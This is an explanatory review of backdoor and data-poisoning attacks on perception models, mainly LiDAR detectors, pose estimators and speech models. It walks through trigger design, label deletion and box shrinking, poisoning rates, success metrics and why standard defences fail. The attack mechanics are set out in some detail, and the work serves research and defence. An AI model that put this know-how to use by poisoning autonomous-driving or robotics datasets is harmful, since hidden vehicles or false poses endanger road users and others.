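# Backdoor attacks on LiDAR object detection, 6-DoF pose estimation and audio models

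## What is a backdoor in a perception model, and how is it measured?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Research on these attacks began with models that classify images and has since spread to other perception models, which turn raw sensor data into a description of the world. These include models that detect objects in laser scans, estimate an object's position and orientation, or process speech.

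### Inputs and outputs

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Each scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have a reflection intensity. A LiDAR detector takes the point cloud and outputs a list of boxes, which may be empty. Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, a heading, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that every later module in a self-driving system relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can end in sudden braking or a collision.

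A six-degrees-of-freedom (6-DoF) pose estimator takes in a colour image, sometimes with a depth map that gives the distance to each pixel. It outputs three numbers for an object's position and three for its rotation. Robots use the result to grasp things, and augmented-reality software uses it to line up graphics with real objects. The output is continuous, so a pose can be off by a millimetre or by half a metre.

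Audio models perform several tasks. Speech command recognition assigns a short clip to one of a fixed list of words. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, define it as a function from a waveform to a label in $\{1, \dots, K\}$ and, like many authors, call it "speech recognition". Speaker verification takes a recording and a claimed identity and decides whether the voice belongs to that enrolled person. Transcription turns speech of any length into text. Only speech command recognition has the same form of output as an image classifier. The form of the output affects what an attacker can aim for and which defences make sense.

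### The original attack and its objective

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea of a backdoored neural network in *BadNets*. They imagined a user who specifies an architecture, pays an outside company to train the network, and accepts the trained weights if their accuracy on held-out data is high enough. A malicious trainer therefore wants a network that passes the user's test but behaves differently from an honestly trained network on any input with some secret property, which Gu and colleagues named the backdoor trigger.

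Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. They added copies of some training images with one bright pixel in the corner, gave the copies a wrong label and retrained the network. They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of true and false digits. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of images with the bright pixel, and their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without the backdoor. In a second experiment, a backdoored detector for US traffic signs classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without the backdoor.

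Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, an attack on LiDAR detectors, write the training objective as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y^*)\sim D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x'),y^*)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures how far its output lies from the annotation. The first term covers clean inputs $x$ with correct annotations $y$. The second covers inputs $x'$ that contain the trigger, with the annotation $y^*$ that the attacker wants. In an attack that hides a car from the detector, $y^*$ is the annotation with the car's box deleted.

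A network can make both terms small because they concern different inputs. As long as the trigger does not appear in clean data, no input has two correct answers. Gu and colleagues checked this for the digits and found that the corner they used was dark in every clean image. The fixed architecture must also have room for the extra rule. Gu and colleagues imagine two networks side by side, one doing the normal task and one looking for the trigger, with a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer when the second network detects the trigger. The attacker cannot add a network, so the weights of the first must do both jobs. Inspection of the trained networks supports this picture. The digit classifiers appeared to have first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger, and a backdoored sign detector had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the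 trigger was present.

The person training the model need not do anything unusual. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) state in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that minimising one ordinary loss over a mix of clean and poisoned examples serves both of the attacker's goals. Each example counts once in that loss, so a handful of poisoned examples contributes little to the total. The attack then depends on a trigger that is easy to learn.

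### What the attacker controls

Papers differ a great deal in how much power they grant the attacker, and a success rate means little without that information.

The most powerful attacker controls the training run. In Gu and colleagues' outsourcing scenario, the attacker trains the model and may change the data, the learning rate or individual weights, as long as the model has the right architecture and passes the accuracy test. Xin and Lv also let their attacker control training, although their attack works by poisoning data.

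A weaker attacker can alter a dataset that other people will use. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume an attacker who changes a small part of a public LiDAR dataset, both the point clouds and the labels, but never sees the victim's model or training code. *6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first backdoor attack on pose estimators, gives the attacker control over the images, depth maps and pose labels of some samples. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker is one of many data contributors, who submits mislabelled samples and cannot see anyone else's.

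An attacker who controls only the scene that a sensor records is weaker still. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, argue that this is the realistic case for driving data, since companies and dataset curators review their labels. Their paper is not quite consistent about what this attacker can do. The conclusion describes someone who can only place an object where a data-collection vehicle will drive past, but the formal threat model also lets the attacker insert altered samples into the training set. The experiments add the trigger's points to existing scans by computer.

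A dirty-label attack changes the annotations as well as the inputs, while a clean-label attack leaves every annotation correct. For example, a real car carrying the trigger is still labelled "car". The second term of the objective then contains no false answers, so the model has to learn the link between trigger and class without them, which makes clean-label attacks harder to carry out.

A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker does not. Black-box attackers often train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim, design the trigger on it, and hope the trigger also works on the victim. According to Parsons and Li, nearly all earlier backdoor attacks on LiDAR detectors were black-box and dirty-label. The one clean-label exception assumed a white-box attacker, a vehicle inside a network of vehicles that share sensor data. The terms can also describe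 the defender. Xin and Lv assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters, and a black-box defender, who knows neither and has only a few clean recordings.

The last part of the threat model is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The number of examples behind that percentage varies widely. Chaturvedi and colleagues use a rate of 15% and train on KITTI, a public collection of street scenes with LiDAR scans, camera images and annotated boxes. Its training split has 3,712 frames, so 15% is about 557 frames. Parsons and Li poison 0.5% of 3,260 frames, or 16 frames. The rate also depends on whether frames or objects are counted. A frame may contain a dozen objects, and Parsons and Li put the trigger on only one car in each of the 16 frames, so the share of altered objects is lower than the share of altered frames.

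Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the poisoning rate. Xin and Lv add $P$ poisoned clips to $N$ clean ones and define the rate as $P/N$. Adding 10 poisoned clips to 100 clean ones therefore gives a rate of 10%, though the poisoned clips make up about 9% of the final set. The gap is small at low rates but grows with the rate, and at a rate of 100% only half of the data is poisoned.

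### Measuring success and normal performance

An attack has to do well on two measures. Clean performance is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it should stay close to the accuracy of a model trained without the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack counts as successful.

For a classifier both are simple. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, who attack models that name the emotion in a voice, define the success rate over $N$ test recordings as

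$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta_p}(T(x_i)) = y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

where $T$ adds the trigger, $f_{\theta_p}$ is the backdoored model, and the bracket counts 1 when the model outputs the target emotion and 0 otherwise. Even this formula needs some care. It runs over all test recordings, including those whose true emotion already is the target. On a balanced set of six emotions, a flawless model with no backdoor would score about 17%.

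Papers on speaker verification often report clean performance as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats a minimal rise in this rate as a sign that an attack is stealthy.

A box predicted by a LiDAR detector usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and it ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Parsons and Li require 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. These thresholds are stricter than they may seem. If a predicted car box matches the true box except that it is shifted forward by a fifth of its length, the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67,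 and the prediction counts as a miss. A box that sits inside the true one with half its length, width and height has an IoU of only 0.125.

Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes the whole list of boxes. The evaluation ranks the boxes by confidence and accepts them from the top down. At each step, precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean of the precision at fixed levels of recall (40 in the version that Parsons and Li use), and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes.

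The attack success rate has no such common standard outside classification:

| Work | Goal of the attack | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A chosen emotion | Share of triggered recordings that receive the target label |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | A vanished object | Share of boxes that disappear |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | A shrunken box | Proportion by which the boxes shrink |
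| Parsons and Li | A pedestrian or cyclist detected as a car | Share of triggered objects that go undetected while a car box appears within 3 metres of the trigger (on their main test model) |
| Guo and colleagues | A false pose | Share of triggered scenes where the pose misses four accuracy limits at once |

The percentages in these rows are not directly comparable. For shrinking, 94% is an amount of change, while for vanishing it would be the share of objects that vanished. The pose criterion counts any sufficiently wrong answer as a success, even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted. Guo and colleagues report a 100% success rate for one estimator with 5% poisoning, but only 8.37% of the triggered predictions were close to the attacker's target pose by their main distance measure.

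### Attacks without poisoning, and the control they call for

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail even though nobody tampered with the model's training. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious program, whereas a backdoor is planted by an attacker. In practice, the two attacks differ in what the attacker must know. Xiang and colleagues note that adversarial attacks on point-cloud classifiers rely on the victim's parameters and seldom work on other models; the best transfer method they cite had a success rate below 65%. A backdoor attacker does not have to search for a weakness because the model learned one during training.

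LiDAR spoofing, by contrast, falsifies the point cloud itself. The attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor, timed so that it registers points where there is no object. A mirror can have a similar effect without electronics. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a roadside mirror redirects the sensor's own beams to a real object, so that a copy of the object appears behind the mirror. In both cases, a detector that reports the phantom object is working correctly, and inspecting its training data would not reveal the attack.

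Ordinary data poisoning alters the training data to make the model worse in general. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time, which a routine accuracy test would expose.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in an experiment. A physical trigger is an object in the scene, so it may hide part of the target or add so many points that any detector would make errors, backdoored or not. To attribute a failure to the backdoor, researchers have to test the same trigger on an unpoisoned model. Huang and colleagues state that a good trigger should have minimal impact on a clean model.

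Gu and colleagues ran this control for a detector they had trained to mislabel any sign with a yellow square. The square lowered average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% in the clean detector and from 86.4% to 1.3% in the backdoored one. About 8 points of that 85-point drop would therefore have occurred without the backdoor. The control matters more when the effect is weaker. After retraining on Swedish signs, the backdoored network lost 13.3 points when the trigger appeared and a clean one lost 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points.

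Guo and colleagues also test estimators trained without poisoned data, and the attack's success rate on triggered scenes is 0.00% for all of them. This is surprisingly low, since one of these estimators misses one of the four accuracy limits on about 16% of scenes without a trigger, although a success requires missing all four on the same scene.

Parsons and Li instead compared their optimised trigger with a random ball of points, which they used to poison a second detector. This comparison shows how much the optimisation helps, but it cannot separate the backdoor's effect from the physical effect of the extra points. On their main test model, the random ball prevented the detection of every pedestrian and cyclist that carried it. Without a test on an unpoisoned detector, it is unclear how many would have gone undetected anyway.

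## Why do methods built for image classifiers not carry over?

An image classifier takes a fixed-size grid of pixels and returns one label. Early work on backdoors relied on both facts. An attacker could paste a patch at a chosen pixel position, and a defender could sort the training set by label or monitor the single predicted label. LiDAR detectors, pose estimators and audio models take other forms of input and process them differently before the decision, which mostly makes attacks harder. They often also return something other than a single label, which mostly makes defense harder.

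### The input

Image backdoor triggers are defined on a grid of pixels. In the BadNets experiment, for example, the bright pixel sat in the same corner of every altered image. A point cloud is an unordered list of coordinates with no pixels, so Xiang and colleagues note that neither of the usual image triggers, a faint perturbation or a pasted patch, applies to it. The number of points on an object also falls as the object moves away from the sensor. Because the scanner records only the surfaces that face it, the same car gives different points from the front and from the side.

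An attacker therefore has to add points, move them, or change some other property of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PointBA*, put adding and moving into one formula. If the rows of an $n \times 3$ matrix $X$ hold the coordinates of $n$ points, the triggered cloud is

$$G(X) = (I - \mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,XA + \mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

Here $A$ is a transformation of the whole cloud, such as a rotation, and $B$ holds the points of a foreign object. The binary vector $\delta$ marks the rows that the foreign points replace. With $\delta = 0$ the trigger is a pure rotation, and with $A = I$ it is a pure insertion.

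A spoken word can begin at any moment in an audio clip, so a trigger placed at a fixed time may overlap silence in one recording and a vowel in the next. If the attack has to work over the air, the loudspeaker, room echoes and microphone all change the trigger before it reaches the model. Pose estimators do take images, so an attacker can paste a patch into the input. But if the trigger is a real object in the scene, its apparent size and shape change with the camera's position, and an estimator that uses a depth map also receives the trigger's distance.

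### Processing before the decision

Point-cloud networks often discard some points before processing the rest. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the classifier kept a random half of 2,048 points. If the attacker inserts five points, all five disappear with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and the measured success rate fell by about that much. Many LiDAR detectors divide space into small cells, called voxels, and summarize the points in each cell, so a small cluster of inserted points can blend into the car-roof points that share its cell.

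Some pose estimators use a network to locate known points of the object in the image, then a geometric solver to find the position and rotation that best fit all the points. Such solvers commonly discard points inconsistent with the majority, so a trigger that displaces two points out of twenty may change nothing. A backdoor has to move most of the points in a way that fits one false pose.

Audio models usually convert the waveform to a spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency in each short window of time. This step commonly discards phase, the alignment of the waves within a window, so a trigger hidden in the phase can be lost. Resampling a recording to 16,000 samples per second removes frequencies above 8,000 hertz.

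### Point-cloud classifiers as an intermediate step

Point cloud classifiers take a different kind of input from image classifiers but still output one label, so they show how the input and its processing alone affect an attack.

Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training point clouds, which were mostly computer-made models of furniture and other objects. When a small sphere was placed beside the object, the networks predicted the attacker's label for 97% to 100% of triggered clouds across four networks and three datasets. A 10-degree rotation about the vertical axis worked on 93% to 100%. Their clean-label version, which added the sphere only to objects already in the target class, had success rates of 47% to 82.5%.

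Xiang and colleagues inserted a cluster of up to 32 points and used a surrogate model to choose its position. They added 15 poisoned clouds to the 8,843 clean ones in the synthetic dataset, and 30 poisoned clouds to a set of 1,800 single objects cut from KITTI's street scans. They tested four cluster shapes on nine pairs of true and false classes, and each of the 36 attacks succeeded on at least 87% of triggered test clouds from the true class.

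These rates depend on nobody cleaning the data. Statistical outlier removal, a common cleaning step, deletes points whose distances to their nearest neighbours are unusual. Xiang and colleagues ran a filter of this type at test time. On the synthetic objects, the attack success rate for a cluster of fixed size fell from 92–95% to 2–63%. When they matched the cluster's density to that of the surrounding point cloud, the rate stayed at 81% or higher.

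Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, applied the cleaning before training, with 10% of the clouds poisoned. They also proposed their own trigger, IRBA, which deforms the object instead of adding to it. It rotates and scales the cloud around 16 anchor points on the surface and smoothly blends the 16 results, so each region deforms slightly differently. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, repeated the comparison on KITTI objects with 5% poisoning. Their own trigger shifts the reflection intensity of some points without changing any coordinates.

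| Trigger | Synthetic objects: no cleaning / outlier removal / plus random rotation | KITTI objects: no cleaning / outlier removal / plus random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sphere | 100% / 17.2% / 11.7% | 99.9% / 0.03% / 0.4% |
| Rotation | 98.3% / 98.6% / 8.4% | 62.8% / 61.7% / 1.0% |
| Local bending (IRBA) | 98.1% / 97.2% / 96.6% | 74.3% / 70.8% / 70.7% |
| Shifted intensity | – | 98.7% / 99.2% / 99.5% |

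The synthetic figures come from Gao and colleagues and the KITTI figures from Ning and colleagues, who used a different network, so results are comparable only within a column group. Outlier removal defeats the sphere trigger but not the rotation trigger, while random rotation during training defeats the rotation trigger. Gao and colleagues tested why in a small experiment with a 10-degree trigger. Random training rotations of up to 10 degrees left attack success at 97.5%, but rotations of up to 20 degrees cut it to 11.7%. Once correctly labelled training clouds also appear at the trigger's angle, that angle no longer predicts the false label. IRBA's trigger is harder to reproduce by chance, but adding five more kinds of random alteration cut its success to 47.5% on the synthetic objects and 21.6% on KITTI. The intensity trigger still achieved 99.6% on KITTI, as expected, because all of these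 alterations change coordinates or delete points.

Outlier removal also lowered accuracy on clean synthetic objects, from 93.2% to 84.4% with the sphere attack but by only 0.3 points with IRBA, so the filter itself does little harm. The larger drop probably occurred because removing the sphere from a poisoned cloud leaves a mislabelled cloud, and one cloud in ten had a false label.

Li and colleagues reported that outlier removal barely affects their sphere trigger, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but the two groups used different trigger sizes and deleted different numbers of points. Li and colleagues' sphere had up to 5% of the points. Gao and colleagues' had 1%, about 10 points out of 1,024, and they deleted 100. *STONE* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) varied both amounts. For a sphere with 1% of the points, deleting 8 points from each cloud left attack success at 99.9% or higher,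 and deleting 10 reduced it to between 15% and 24%. With two spheres, which have twice as many points, deleting 10 had almost no effect. A claim that a trigger survives outlier removal is therefore of little use without the number of deleted points.

STONE's main contribution concerns the target. Earlier point-cloud triggers of this kind led to a single class fixed in advance, while Shan and colleagues let the position of the sphere select among four. They poisoned 1% of the training clouds in total, about a quarter of a percent per class, and reached average success rates of 94% to 99% with one sphere and above 99% with a pair. Their theoretical argument treats the trained network as a comparison of each new input with the training examples. Similarity between two triggered clouds falls roughly as $\exp(-\gamma L^2 d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the trigger positions and $\gamma$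 and $L$ are constants of the model, so triggers that are far enough apart hardly interfere. In a test with clouds scaled to a cube of side 1, success dropped to about 5% when the sphere moved 0.26 from its training position. (The coordinates they list for that position give 0.35.)

This sensitivity to position comes from the training, so the attacker can decide whether position matters. When Li and colleagues varied the sphere's position at random in the poisoned clouds, their dirty-label attack worked wherever the sphere appeared.

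### What an attacker can aim for when the output is a list

A classifier's backdoor can only change the label. For detectors that draw boxes in ordinary images, each image's annotation lists the class and box corners of every object, and an attacker can edit that list in several ways. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) defined four attacks and tested them on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with "person" as the target class.

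| Attack | Edit to the annotations | Images poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification | Relabel each object that carries a trigger as "person" and keep its box | 30% | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification | Relabel every object in the image as "person"; one trigger in the image's corner | 30% | 47–76% |
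| Object disappearance | Delete the "person" boxes that carry a trigger | 20% | 55–80% |

The order of the success rates makes sense. The detector only has to recognize the trigger to generate an object, but making a person vanish requires the trigger to cancel features the detector has learned from thousands of other people. For global misclassification, a pattern in one corner has to change the predicted classes of objects on the far side of the image. As a control, Chan and colleagues tested the same trigger on clean detectors, and fewer than 5% of the people disappeared from the detections.

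The attacks also differ in how well they survive further training. Chan and colleagues took detectors backdoored on COCO, a large image collection, and retrained them on clean images from a smaller one. Object generation still succeeded 92–94% of the time and disappearance 51–63%, but the success rates of the two misclassification attacks fell to 14–18%. The researchers attribute this drop to class names covering different things in the two collections ("tv" includes computer monitors in only one), which weakens the link between the old features and the false label.

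Later attacks combine these goals. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, describe scene-level attacks such as Detector Collapse, where one trigger causes false objects, wrong classes and disappearances across the whole image. *DETOUR* (2026) cites AnywhereDoor, in which a single trigger at any location can cause misclassification or disappearance.

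The four BadDet attacks add objects, remove them or change their class, but do not change the geometry of a real object's box. On LiDAR data, Chaturvedi and colleagues also shrink the box, which can matter to a vehicle that plans its path around the box's edges. In pose estimation there may be only one known object and no class to change, so the attacker shifts the position or rotation and can choose how far and in which direction. A transcript, like a detector's output, is a list of variable length. The attacker can insert, delete or replace words, much as BadDet inserts, deletes and relabels boxes, or can substitute a whole sentence. Speaker verification has only two possible outputs, and an attacker usually wants a false acceptance.

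Because a detector outputs a list of boxes, an attack's success is also harder to measure. Chan and colleagues count an object as misclassified if a box of the target class appears on it. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out that the detector can return a second box with the true class in the same place. They reran BadDet's regional attack on COCO with three detectors. By the usual measure, it succeeded on more than 99% of triggered objects, well above the original figures for COCO, yet the detectors still detected 45% to 76% of those objects as their true class. A vehicle would then receive both "person" and "car" for the same spot, and its response would depend on the software that processes the detections.

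Dunnett and colleagues reduced this share to about 3% or less by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever a box on a triggered object keeps its true class. Their attacker must control the training run, which is a much stronger assumption than BadDet's, where the attacker only poisons the dataset. They also warn against measuring disappearance by a fall in mean average precision. One earlier attack set the height and width of the poisoned boxes to zero, and the trained detectors produced duplicate and phantom boxes, which lower mean average precision even when the object has not disappeared.

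### Why the defences lose their footing

For each input $x$, a classifier produces one vector of class probabilities $p(x)$ and, in the layer before, one feature vector $h(x)$. Well-known defences use these two outputs. STRIP overlays a suspicious input with various clean ones and computes the entropy of the predictions, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. If the entropy stays low whatever the overlay, a trigger probably determines the prediction. Spectral Signatures groups training examples by label and looks for outlying feature vectors within each group. Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for a small change that would make the classifier assign that label to all inputs. Wang and colleagues state that classifier defences, including Neural Cleanse, implicitly assume a single label, an assumption that fails for detectors.

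A detector returns a set

$$f(x) = \{(c_j, b_j, s_j)\}_{j=1}^{M(x)}$$

of classes, boxes and confidence scores, and the number of boxes $M(x)$ depends on the scene. A frame with six cars and two pedestrians belongs to no single label group. Its features could come from the whole scene, where the untouched objects dominate, or from each box separately, but an object that has vanished has no box to take them from. Entropy runs into the same problem. The obvious substitute is the mean over all boxes,

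$$\bar H(x) = \frac{1}{M(x)} \sum_{j=1}^{M(x)} H(p_j)$$

If the attack removes the only object in the scene, then $M(x) = 0$ and the mean is undefined. If it affects one box among twenty, the other nineteen dilute the signal.

Chan and colleagues tested this version of STRIP. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, it accepted at least 30% of the poisoned images for each of the four attacks, partly because the attacks shift entropy in different directions. A trigger that creates or relabels an object lowers entropy by making the prediction unusually confident, whereas one that hides an object raises it by reducing the probability of the true class. They also tested a method that inspects whole models, and it classified 17 of 30 models correctly, hardly better than chance.

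Dunnett and colleagues point out that most detectors score each candidate box against the classes and treat a low score for every class as "background", so a disappearance is a misclassification with background as the target. A defender could therefore apply a classifier's defence to each candidate, but the search becomes much larger. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) mention detectors with 20,000 candidates per image, nearly all of which are background in any clean scene. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger also require the attack's source and target classes, and Wang and colleagues note that scene-level attacks have no such pair.

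Some defences do carry over. Fine-tuning on clean data does not require each input to have a single label, and Dunnett and colleagues applied it directly to detectors. Altering the input before it reaches the model is also possible, but this harms a detector more than it would a classifier. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a blur that weakened the trigger also reduced the detector's mean average precision from 78.3% to 42.8%, because precise boxes depend on the sharp edges that blur removes.

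A pose estimator that outputs six numbers has no class probabilities, so the entropy above is undefined for it. A defender could instead measure how much the pose varies. In transcription, there are too many possible labels to try each one, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{15}$ five-word sentences. Speech command recognition is a classification task, so a defender can at least apply the classifier defences there.

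The same change in outputs gives "attack success" a different meaning in each task:

| Task and goal | What counts as success | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of images, point clouds or speech commands | The model gives the target label | Inputs that already belonged to the target class |
| Detection: false object | A box of the target class appears at the trigger | Damage to other boxes in the scene |
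| Detection: wrong class | A box of the target class covers the object | A second box with the true class |
| Detection: disappearance | No confident box of the true class remains on the object | Objects that the trigger physically hides |
| Detection: resized box | The box shrinks or grows | Whether the object still counts as detected |
| Pose estimation | The error exceeds set limits, or the pose lies near the attacker's target | Under the first criterion, whether the attacker chose the error |
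| Speaker verification | The system accepts a recording from the wrong person | Recordings it would have accepted without the trigger |
| Transcription | The text contains or equals the attacker's words | If containing them is enough, errors in the rest of the text |

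## How do altered labels make a LiDAR detector lose or shrink an object?

A LiDAR detector learns what counts as an object from the boxes in its training annotations. An attacker who can edit them can teach it an exception, for example that a car with a large object on its roof is not a car. How well the detector learns the exception depends on how it turns points into boxes and how its training loss treats a missing or altered box.

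### From points to boxes

A LiDAR scan of a street contains around 100,000 points at irregular positions, but convolutional networks need a regular grid. VoxelNet (2018) divides the space around the vehicle into a grid of voxels. A small network condenses the points in each occupied voxel into one feature vector, and 3D convolutions then combine each voxel with its neighbours. Most voxels are empty, so much of this computation is wasted. SECOND, also from 2018, uses sparse convolutions to skip the empty regions.

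PointPillars (2019) sorts the points into vertical columns, called pillars, without dividing them by height, and condenses each pillar into one feature vector. Seen from above, the pillars form a flat image that fast 2D convolutions can process. An object on a car's roof shares its pillars with the roof beneath it, so both contribute to the same feature vectors. In a voxel detector, a large enough object would occupy some voxels of its own.

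Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD don't use a grid, and instead predict boxes from features computed in the neighbourhoods of selected points. 3DSSD uses farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen, so it tends to keep a few points from any isolated cluster. Voxel and pillar detectors also discard points. Parsons and Li note that they keep only a limited number per cell, which can remove some of a trigger's points before the network processes it.

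VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars produce their final boxes in much the same way. They place candidate boxes of typical object size at regular positions on the ground. For each candidate, they predict a confidence score and corrections to its position, size and heading. They then remove boxes that overlap a more confident box for the same object.

### What the detector learns from a false annotation

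A dirty-label attack on such a detector has four steps:

1. The attacker picks some training frames and adds the trigger's points to one or more vehicles in each.
2. The attacker deletes those vehicles' boxes from the annotation, or changes their size, and leaves the other boxes alone.
3. The victim trains a detector on these frames together with clean ones.
4. Once the detector is in use, a vehicle with the trigger on it comes within range of the sensor.

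To see what happens in the third step, consider a typical loss for a detector with candidate boxes:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_+}\Big[\sum_i L_{\text{cls}}(p_i, t_i) + \beta \sum_{i:\,t_i = 1} L_{\text{box}}(r_i, r_i^*)\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that candidate $i$ contains a car. The target $t_i$ is 1 if the candidate overlaps an annotated box well and 0 if it overlaps none. $N_+$ is the number of candidates with target 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The second sum compares the predicted corrections $r_i$ with the correct ones $r_i^*$ only for candidates that match an annotated box.

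Deleting a box changes $t_i$ from 1 to 0 for the candidates around the vehicle. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the raw score is $p_i - t_i$. If the detector gives a candidate a 90% probability of being a car, the derivative is −0.1 with the box in place, and training raises the score slightly. Without the box, the derivative is +0.9, so training lowers the score with a gradient nine times as large. Training on cars without the trigger still raises the score, and the network can fit both kinds of example by lowering the score only when the trigger's points are present.

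Many detectors use a variant called focal loss, which multiplies each candidate's loss by $(1-q_i)^\gamma$, where $q_i$ is the probability the detector gives to the annotated answer and $\gamma$ is usually 2. This is meant to stop thousands of easy background candidates from outweighing the few real objects. It also helps the attacker by giving a large weight to a car whose box has been removed from the labels. Such a car with $q_i = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.81, while a patch of empty road with $q_i = 0.99$ has a weight of 0.0001.

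Resizing works mainly through the second sum. The correction for length is commonly $\log(l/l_a)$, where $l$ is the annotated length and $l_a$ the candidate's. If the attacker cuts the annotated length to a quarter, this target drops by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the detector learns to report a car in the right place but with the wrong size. If the cut is drastic, candidates of normal car size barely overlap the tiny box, so the matching rule may treat some or all of them as background, and the attack partly resembles deletion.

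Deleting boxes worked in the MOBA experiments by Chaturvedi and colleagues, where about 95% of the targeted boxes vanished from VoxelNet's output. In the earlier *BadFusion* (2024), an attack on detectors that combine LiDAR with a camera, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues had argued that deletion is ineffective because a deleted box no longer appears in the training objective. That is true of the second sum but not of the first, which also covers background. They instead moved the box's centre to half or twice its distance. This also turns the vehicle's true location into background, so its success is no evidence against deletion.

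### The first attack on a LiDAR detector

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of backdoors in LiDAR detectors. In its scenario, the attacker is one of several data providers and wants to hide a vehicle from the car behind it. The attacker cannot see the other providers' data or the training process, but knows the detector's architecture and uses it to train a surrogate model. Parsons and Li list this attack as black-box, although their own definition of the term would rule out knowledge of the architecture.

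Zhang and colleagues point out that changing existing LiDAR points would mean changing the shape of real objects, so they add points instead. Their trigger is the cluster of points that an extra object on the vehicle's roof would produce. They simulate laser beams hitting this object from different directions so the cluster in the training data resembles what a real scanner would record.

The position on the roof matters because detectors rely on geometry. Zhang and colleagues choose it by solving

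$$\max_{c} \sum_{x} \big\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_c) \big\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert c - v \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

where $x_c$ is the scan $x$ with the trigger centred at $c$, $v$ is the vehicle's centre, and $\phi$ gives the surrogate's average features in the region of the vehicle. The constraint keeps the trigger on the roof. A position that changes the features strongly gives the victim's network a clear signal to associate with the missing box. Many detectors first convert points into cell values such as "occupied" or "empty", which have no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced this step with a smooth approximation.

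Their main target was PIXOR, a detector that works on a grid seen from above. They trained it on 3,187 clean KITTI frames plus about 520 poisoned frames, which made up 14% of the final set. In each poisoned frame, two-thirds of the vehicles had the trigger and no box. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying vehicles the detector missed in 100 test frames.

| Radius of the spherical trigger | Success, random position on the roof | Success, optimised position | Loss of recall on clean scans, optimised position |
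|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 53% | 71% | 2% |
| 0.3 m | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| 0.4 m | 74% | 92% | 7% |

With the largest sphere and 2% of frames poisoned (about 65), the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time. It also worked on other detectors, succeeding 83% of the time on PointPillars and 63% on VoxelNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VoxelNet resisted better because its training randomly alters the scans, which may teach it more robust vehicle features.

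These figures count every missed vehicle, including any that the detector would have missed without a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues give no figure for an unpoisoned detector facing the same roof object. Still, the attack's success rate with the same sphere rose from somewhat over 50% to 92% as the poisoning rate grew from 2% to 14%. If the sphere only disturbed the LiDAR scan physically, its effect would not depend on the poisoning rate, so a large part of the effect must come from the backdoor.

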